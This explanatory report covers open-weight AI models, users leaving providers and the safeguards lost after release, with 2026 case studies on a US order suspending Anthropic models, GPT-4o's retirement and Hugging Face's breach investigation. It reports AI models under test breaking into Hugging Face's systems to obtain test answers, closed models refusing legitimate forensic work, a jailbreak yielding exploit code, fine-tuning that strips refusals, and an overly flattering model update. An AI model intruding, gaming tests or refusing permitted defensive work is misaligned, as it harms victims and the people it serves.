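# Open-weight AI models: exit from providers and the loss of safeguards

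## What open-weight models are and what exit means

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else has to use the model through the developer's service or through a cloud company with a licence to offer it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed.

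The argument over open-weight models is partly about power and partly about safety. Someone who can download a good model can switch to it when a provider raises its prices, changes the product or cuts off service, perhaps on its government's orders. But a developer that releases the weights loses most of its means of stopping misuse.

### Weights, and who runs the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI stores most of them at a little over four bits each, so the file is 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes). Training that model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on a single chip. Copying it takes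 about an hour and a half on a 100-megabit connection, and the copy runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has.

The largest open-weight models, however, take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

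Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of openness that developers can choose from. The most closed is a model that no outsider can interact with. The next three are chat applications, programming interfaces (APIs) through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model, and APIs that also let the customer fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which can change its skills and what it refuses to do. The weights stay with the developer at all four of these levels. The last three levels start with downloadable weights and end with weights, code and training data that anyone may use for any purpose.

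Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can access the model through a third-party host or host it themselves. A third-party host is a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user owns or controls.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who can filter, monitor or cut off use |
|---|---|---|
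| Closed model, through the developer or a licensed cloud | The developer, and any cloud it licenses | The developer and the cloud |
| Open-weight model on a third-party host | Anyone who wants them | The host, for its own customers only |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | Anyone who wants them | The user |

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. A control point is a place where someone can still apply a safeguard or withdraw access. The developer and the host are the obvious control points, but a chip supplier or an app store can also be one, so even a self-hosting user depends on someone else. A customer of a third-party host still has a provider, but can easily switch because a rival host can offer exactly the same model.

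### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

People often call these models "open source", but the label usually does not fit. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that a programmer would edit, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It was unclear what the equivalent was for an AI system, so the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, wrote a separate one. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the freedom to use, study, share and modify a system. In practice, as InfoQ (2024) reported, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and data processing, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release all the data itself.

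Most downloadable models are not fully open source because their developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also have restrictive licences, and Meta supplies code for running them but not for training them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but described them only as open-weight. The Open Source Initiative complains of "openwashing" by companies that call restricted models open source.

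Holding a model's weights makes a person only partly independent of its provider. They can keep the model and alter it, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or follow the same recipe to make its successor. For the next version, they depend on the original developer or another one releasing weights again.

### What the holder gains and what the developer gives up

Someone with a copy of the weights can do several things that a customer of a closed model cannot:

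- Run the model offline, so that sensitive data stays on the premises and no outside company can switch the model off.
- Pin a version, meaning keep using exactly the same weights for as long as they like. The provider of a closed model can change or retire it.
- Fine-tune without asking anyone. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The same freedom lets people train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.
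- Change host, or leave hosts altogether, and take the model along, including any fine-tuning they hold a copy of.

According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models (2024)*, the developer of an open model gives up exclusive control over what happens next, while the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, restrict or block access when it finds malicious use. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

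Tse and colleagues point out that many safety procedures for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, assume that the developer can gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. After an open release, the developer can do none of these. It cannot see patterns of abuse, trace an incident to a user or ban an account. It can publish a fix, but the fix only works for people who choose to install it.

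Some safeguards are released with the weights. Trained refusals are part of the model, so every copy starts out with them. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers and aren't included in the release. OpenAI told businesses that in some settings they would need to add safeguards to match the protections in its products. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. How far developers can make refusals resist removal is a question for experiments. A good safety result for a closed system is therefore weaker evidence about the same model after release than it seems, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued early in this debate.

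Developers usually publish a model card, a document describing what a model does and how it performed in tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards provide information but cannot set binding limits or settle who is responsible when a later user changes the model.

Whether a given release is dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. To estimate this for gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its internal threshold for "High" capability. It also found that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model, as released, came close to the fine-tuned version, so the release did not add much risk.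 The test is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and still add up to a large one.

### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM-2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Microsoft had no way to delete the copies people had downloaded.

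Microsoft also had no legal right to recall WizardLM-2. It had released the model under Apache 2.0, so people who kept copies were within their rights. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who releases something under an open-source licence cannot later withdraw the permissions or stop people from passing on further copies. The paper proposes licences that would let a developer add restrictions or revoke permission entirely. The developer would have to act in good faith, give notice and apply the change to everyone at once. Such a licence would influence companies that care about compliance but do little about people who don't. The paper also notes that changing the licence files alone is unlikely to reach every downstream copy.

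Sites such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misuse. But a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

This permanence is also the main attraction for many users. A hospital that builds its records system around a downloaded model can count on keeping it, because nobody can take it back, including the developer and the developer's government.

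### Exit, voice and leverage

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, organisation or state they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation learns that something is wrong but not what. Voice is slower and more confrontational, but it lets people explain the problem. Loyalty can keep people from leaving and give voice time to work.

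Hirschman worried that easy exit often weakens voice, even though a complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave. In his example, a publicly funded school declines, and the parents who care most about quality, and can afford it, move their children to private schools. The school loses the critics best able to say what went wrong, and it has no financial incentive to change. Hirschman even suggested that a tight monopoly might be preferable in such cases, because those parents would stay and complain. He saw something similar in Latin American governments that encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

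Exit doesn't always weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving led those who wanted to stay to protest, and Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together there.

Leverage is the power to get better terms because one could credibly leave. It also requires a provider that would mind. Plenty of parents could leave Hirschman's school, but the school had no reason to mind losing them. With AI models, a threat to leave is believable only if the user can afford the alternative and the alternative is good enough. Whether it is good enough depends on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.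 Even when a model's weights are closed, others can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

As in Hirschman's school example, exit may leave those who remain with less of a voice. Organisations with their own engineers and hardware can move to open weights most easily, and they are probably also the customers best placed to argue with a provider. Similarly, a state with a model to fall back on may have less reason to bargain with other governments over a collective slowdown in AI development.

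Being able to leave an AI provider matters for more than price and service. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures come to rely on AI instead of people. The paper argues that these systems serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces people in more roles. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to resist, and the result could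 be effectively permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to scenarios of this kind and observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, though, leaving an AI provider is a form of consumer choice, so it is one of the controls they expect to weaken.

### Three claims about open weights

Supporters and critics of open-weight models make three claims that evidence, most of it from 2026, can help to check.

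1. Open weights give people and governments leverage over AI providers, and over the states behind those providers. Tse and colleagues count the diffusion of power beyond a few countries and companies among the main benefits of open release.
2. Open weights remove the control points at which someone could have applied a safeguard. In its strong form the claim is that nothing useful remains after release. A weaker form allows that hosts, sharing sites and hardware suppliers can still do part of the job.
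3. Open weights press closed providers to loosen their own safeguards. A customer who meets a refusal can go and use an open-weight model, so every refusal might cost the closed provider some business.

The claims about leverage and about loosening both assume that providers change their behaviour because they fear losing customers. If they do, what they offer will depend on what the departing customers wanted, which might be lower prices, firmer guarantees of service or fewer refusals.

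## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two newest models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, and most customers went without them for nearly three weeks. The episode is a useful test of the claim about leverage because customers lost access even though Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

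### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

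At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

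The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came at 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

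The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code.

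One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Commerce Department had no way to recall it. If Anthropic's tests are right (and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result), the jailbreak added little risk, and the order took away an ability that attackers could still get by downloading Kimi.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research.

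The government obtained a stricter filter, which Anthropic could apply to every user at once because the model ran only on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. With open weights, neither the recall nor the new filter would have reached existing copies. The law firm Paul, Weiss gave a similar warning in its commentary on the order. Central control over access allowed the US government both to demand a fix and to cut off a hospital in Manchester.

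### What Europeans said and did

Politicians across Europe treated the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too much on American technology. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

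Governments then had to take their complaints to Washington. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU held talks with the White House, and the British government asked for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance". Threatening to leave Anthropic would have been pointless because Anthropic was already trying to restore the service.

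On 15 June 2026 the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, published *Dependence Day?*, a short note that describes the shutdown as the arrival of the "kill switch", meaning the remote suspension of a digital service. The Council described the shutdown as a measure against non-US users, although Americans lost the models too. It also cited the earlier, less publicised case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the US sanctioned him in 2025.

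The Council wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers, and it wanted rules that make it easier to switch services. It also wanted Europe to reserve computing power for its own developers and recruit foreign engineers affected by the US restrictions. It defended open models, partly because outsiders can audit them. But it thought Europe would be taking a risk if it built only applications and assumed that somebody else's models would always be available. It counted reliance on Chinese models as a vulnerability, along with reliance on American ones.

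Researchers disagreed about whether Europe could build its own capable models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said in a statement published by the Science Media Center that Europe had to develop and run such models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He preferred contracts that guarantee access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His proposal would give Europe leverage even if it could not stop relying on American providers, because Washington does care about trade.

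Businesses were less sure they wanted to change anything. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites research by the cloud platform CUDO Compute in which 46% of UK organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. But 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives Warner speaks to still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty.

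The Information reported that developers who had built apps on Fable 5 and lost it days later were taking more interest in open models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was already experimenting with Kimi and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though its chief executive gave cost as the reason. Investors also seemed to expect some customers to leave. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, when the company released GLM-5.2.

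There is little sign that this prospect got the order lifted. The UK asked for an exemption and did not get one, and the controls ended after Anthropic had built a new filter and made its commitments to the US government. The worry about losing foreign customers did come up in the American debate. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that restricting exports could hand Chinese developers a victory, and more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking for the models back. If open weights gave foreign users any leverage, it came through Washington's fear of losing influence over the long run.

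### Which fallbacks would have worked

Users preparing for another shutdown can choose among several kinds of fallback, which differ in which government can restrict them. The table compares how each would fare under an order like the one in June and under a wider order that stopped foreigners from using any leading US model.

| Fallback for a user outside the US | Order against Anthropic's newest models | Order against all leading US models | Who could still cut it off |
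|---|---|---|---|
| Second US closed provider | Works | Fails | The provider or the US government |
| Non-US closed provider | Works | Works, unless it depends on a US cloud | The provider or its own government |
| Open-weight model on a US cloud | Works | Works unless the order also covers the cloud; the user can then move it | The cloud company or the US government, on that cloud only |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Works | Works | Nobody remotely, though the user's own government could ban its use |

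Japan considered using a second US provider and suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Ten days after Gordon reported this, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the US government had approved. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI had not wanted a staggered release, and the administration lifted the restrictions in early July. Japan would still have had a good model to use, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 remained on sale, but it could not have counted on getting the newest one.

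How much a second US provider helps depends on why the government acted. According to the law firm Steptoe, Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. If Anthropic was the target, moving to OpenAI would be a sensible precaution. If the concern was jailbreaks, every provider is exposed to the same risk, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all of them.

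This is why having many closed providers did not protect customers from this threat. If a hospital can use three American providers, and each independently has a 1% chance of cutting it off in a given year, the hospital has a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three that year. If there is also a 1% chance that the US government orders all three to stop, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1%, and adding more American providers will not lower it. Competition between providers protects customers against bankruptcies, price rises and bad products, but much less against a government with power over all the providers.

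A wider order is plausible. In August 2026 the administration completed a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls voluntary in name only. The government had still not published the framework in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

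A French customer could use a closed provider outside the US, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. An order addressed to American developers would not directly reach that customer. The customer would still depend on the provider and its home government, though with Mistral that government would be the customer's own. The provider might also run its service on an American cloud, and its models might not be good enough. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years.

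When an open-weight model runs on a US cloud, the cloud company can cut off access, even though the model's developer cannot. Putting the servers in Europe would not fully solve this. The French AI and Digital Council said of American services in general that hosting on French soil might help in negotiations but could not rule out a cut-off.

The user can still move the model to a European host such as UpCloud in Helsinki, though this might take days or weeks. The new host would need spare chips, which everyone would want at once in a wide shutdown. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from foreign companies, and the US and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Commission's plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity would take five to seven years.

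Someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware in their own country would have noticed no change on 12 June, and a wider order would not have stopped the model either. Blockchain Commons, a non-profit that promotes user control of digital systems, drew this lesson from the shutdown and urged people to own both the model and the hardware. Owners would still eventually need to buy replacement chips, which can be subject to export controls.

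Self-hosting also does not exempt anyone from the law. This matters most for American companies, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Washington might bar US firms from using them, as some people expect it to. A company could keep running a banned model in secret, but a bank or a hospital would not.

### What a fallback needs and what it can replace

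Anthropic gave its customers no useful warning. The models went offline just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived, on a Friday evening. Users could still download open-weight models afterwards, so they did not strictly need a copy in advance. They did need software that could work with a different model, and either hardware or a contract with a host. For many organisations, the cost of the hardware is the biggest obstacle.

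The legal and technical checks also take time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might be calling Fable 5, including tools that switch automatically to the newest Claude model. It also warned that replacing the model could require a new review of data handling, promises to customers and industry rules. A company's fallback is incomplete until the company has tested it on real work.

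Even a well-prepared fallback may be less capable than the model it replaces. According to Gordon, DeepSeek's open-weight V4 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the best models. Anthropic never switched off Opus 4.8, which was newer than Opus 4.6, so the best fallback for most users in June was probably another closed model from Anthropic. It was also the easiest to adopt, because users only had to change the model name in their requests.

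V4 was much cheaper than Fable 5, at $3.48 per million tokens of output against $50. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models process.) Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observes that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. An open-weight model may already be good enough to summarise documents or answer routine customer questions. But the companies doing that work had little need for Fable 5, so they lost the least when it disappeared.

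Users who needed abilities that only the newest models had, such as the cyber defenders using Mythos 5, lost the most. One security research firm thought GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos. Kahn doubted it because, although GLM-5.2 could find many of the same vulnerabilities, nothing indicated that it could combine them into a working attack by itself, the ability that made Mythos special. Defenders could have moved part of their work to GLM-5.2 but would have had to wait to do the rest.

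The immediate harm was small, as Blockchain Commons concedes, because the models were only days old and few organisations can have depended on them. A shutdown of every leading US model after years of use would be far worse, and a self-hosted model would then be much more useful, even if it were six months behind. Its owner would also need somebody to keep releasing better models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to do this, and concluded that Europe needs several providers of its own.

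### When the company decides: GPT-4o

Companies as well as governments withdraw models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some thought of it as a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired it as planned.

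Complaints from GPT-4o's users worked the first time but not the second. These users were 0.1% of the hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, which is still a lot of people, but OpenAI could do without them. They could leave for Claude or Gemini, but neither offered GPT-4o. In this respect they were worse off than Fable 5's users, who mostly wanted a capable model and could get much of what they needed from another one. An open-weight model of equal ability would not have satisfied people who wanted GPT-4o in particular.

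If GPT-4o's weights had been downloadable, users would not have needed their own hardware, because a third-party host could have served them for as long as they were willing to pay. The host could even have been American, since no government was trying to stop people from using the model. Users would have lost OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model and, unless they could export it, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so the model might have felt a little different.

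OpenAI would also have lost its ability to correct the model. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. If it had released the weights of that version, people could have gone on using it, including those most easily harmed by a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to a relative's suicide. A company facing such claims can change or retire a closed model for all its users. If the weights are public, users can keep a copy, and those most eager to do so may include some of the people the company most wants to protect.

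## Hugging Face and the cost of running GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models, tried to use leading closed models to investigate a break-in. The models were working normally but refused much of the job. Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. This is the kind of exit that supporters of open weights have in mind. How many other organisations could do the same depends mostly on hardware and money.

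### The break-in and the refusals

From 9 to 13 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the breach was the work of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at cyberattacks, with their refusals reduced, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

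Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The agents were to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

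*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable 5 had returned about two weeks earlier with a stricter filter, which may have caused some of the refusals, but Hugging Face also had trouble with Opus.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a longer report published on 27 July, again names GLM-5.2 as the model used for the investigation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that Hugging Face used a compressed version made by the chip company NVIDIA. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

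Hugging Face said that running GLM-5.2 on its own systems let it analyse the attack without a provider's safeguards blocking the work, and kept the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company. Keeping the data inside would have mattered even if the closed models' safeguards had not blocked the analysis, since few companies want to send a record of their stolen credentials to an outside provider. Renting GLM-5.2 from a third-party host might have avoided the safeguards, but the data would still have left the company.

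Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

### What the case does not prove

The closed models refused the work, so nobody knows whether they would have done it better than GLM-5.2. The comparison between hours and days is with the usual way of investigating such an attack, not with another model. Some coverage credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face described using it only for the analysis.

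Defenders may also be able to avoid refusals without open weights. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, it might not have needed to switch. But it would still have had to send the log to an outside company, and that company would have decided who counted as a defender.

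Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were. That was true because OpenAI had itself lowered the safeguards for a test, though Hugging Face suspected at the time either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The incident is therefore poor evidence that criminals get around the safeguards on closed models, and no evidence that they use open-weight ones.

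Hugging Face also has an interest in the story, since its business depends on open models and Delangue has opposed restrictions on them. Even so, the company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, quickly used it to argue for fewer limits on American models.

GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, which complicates matters further. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. This is a little too strong, because Hugging Face could also have tried an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. But the larger gpt-oss model was almost a year old and has less than a sixth as many weights as GLM-5.2. Sherman accepts that Chinese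 models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone can exploit later. Running a model in-house keeps data away from its developer but does not remove a flaw in the weights.

### Fitting the model into memory

Running GLM-5.2 at a useful speed requires enough fast memory to hold all of its weights at once. NVIDIA (2026) lists 753 billion weights on the model card for its compressed version, while Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists 744 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis traces the larger number to a count of the weights in the released files (753,329,940,480) and the smaller one to a headline figure that Z.ai gave for the earlier GLM-5. The larger number is therefore the one to use when working out how much hardware to buy.

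Eight bits make a byte, so GLM-5.2 stored at 8 bits per weight takes one byte for each weight, or 753 gigabytes (GB). Storing it at 16 bits doubles this, and 4 bits halves it. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, notes that the official set-up instructions for one popular program are written for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB.

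| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Left over on a 1,128 GB server |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,507 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 | 753 GB | 375 GB |
| 4 | 377 GB in theory, about 464 GB in practice | 664 GB |

The 16-bit figure matches the 1.51 terabytes that *GLM-5.2* (Newkirk, 2026) gives for the full download. A running model uses the leftover memory to keep track of the text it is working on, and it needs more as documents get longer and more people use the model at once. GLM-5.2 can handle about a million tokens at a time, so one long job can use a lot of this memory.

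The practical 4-bit figure comes from NVIDIA's version of GLM-5.3, a later model with the same number of weights. It is higher than the theoretical figure partly because NVIDIA compresses only some of the weights. The compression has little effect on quality. NVIDIA compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2 on five tests, including graduate-level science questions and scientific programming, and the scores differed by less than one point on each. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher on three.

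GLM-5.2 needs much less computation than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, along with one that it always uses. Each token therefore uses only about 40 billion of the model's 753 billion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so the owner has to keep all the weights in memory. This design saves electricity and time but not memory, so it suits a company with a rack of chips much better than a person with a laptop.

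Smaller machines can hold the 4-bit version. Eigen AI Labs' *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* recommends eight workstation cards with 96 GB each, or 768 GB in total. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that NVIDIA tested GLM-5.3 on two DGX Stations, powerful computers that fit beside a desk. Together they generated up to 608 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests, or about 38 tokens a second for each request. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385 tokens a second, and the average request took seven and a half minutes. Two of these machines would be enough for a small team but not for a large company.

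### Renting a server or paying per token

An organisation can buy this hardware, rent it by the hour or pay a host for each token. Rents depend on the chip, the length of the contract and market conditions. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, or $17,520 for a month of about 730 hours, excluding the cost of an engineer to maintain it. A rent of $2 or $4 would lower or raise this figure and the break-even points below by a third.

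The server pays for itself only if the organisation would otherwise spend more than it costs on tokens. Hosts charge less for input, the text a model reads, than for output, the text it writes. The table assumes that the model reads ten tokens for every one it writes, as it might when working through a large body of code. The table takes its GLM-5.2 prices from ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), as listed on 29 October, and its Claude prices from Tom's Hardware, as reported after GLM-5.2 came out in June.

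| What the server would replace | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly use at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 from Morph, the cheapest listed host for this job | $0.226 / $2.21 | 43 billion tokens |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai | $1.40 / $4.40 | 10.5 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | 2.6 billion tokens |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 1.3 billion tokens |

To beat Morph's price, the server would have to process about 16,400 tokens a second, day and night, including about 1,500 that it generated. Beating Z.ai's price would still take about 4,000 a second. An office that works 40 hours a week leaves its server idle three quarters of the time, so it would need four times those speeds during working hours. A host avoids this idle time by sharing each server among many customers.

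Discounts for repeated text further weaken the case for self-hosting. AI agents often reread the same files, and Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens for input its servers have recently processed. If nearly all input were repeated, the break-even point against Z.ai would rise from 10.5 billion tokens a month to about 27 billion.

Self-hosting looks much better when the alternative is an expensive closed model. The 1.3 billion tokens in the last row come to 6.4 million a month for each of 200 employees, which is plausible for programmers who use coding agents all day. But a company that finds GLM-5.2 good enough to replace Fable 5 could save even more by paying a hosting provider to run it. Cost alone is rarely a reason to self-host. Better reasons are privacy and the assurance that nobody else can switch off or change the model.

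Suppose that in Hugging Face's investigation, each of the 17,000 recorded actions took up 2,000 tokens and the agents read the whole log ten times. Those 340 million tokens would cost about $480 at Z.ai's input price. Renting the eight-chip server for a week would cost about $4,000. Either sum is small for a company dealing with a break-in. The harder requirements are staff who can set the model up and somewhere secure to run it at short notice, and Hugging Face had both.

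### Kimi K3 and models for a laptop

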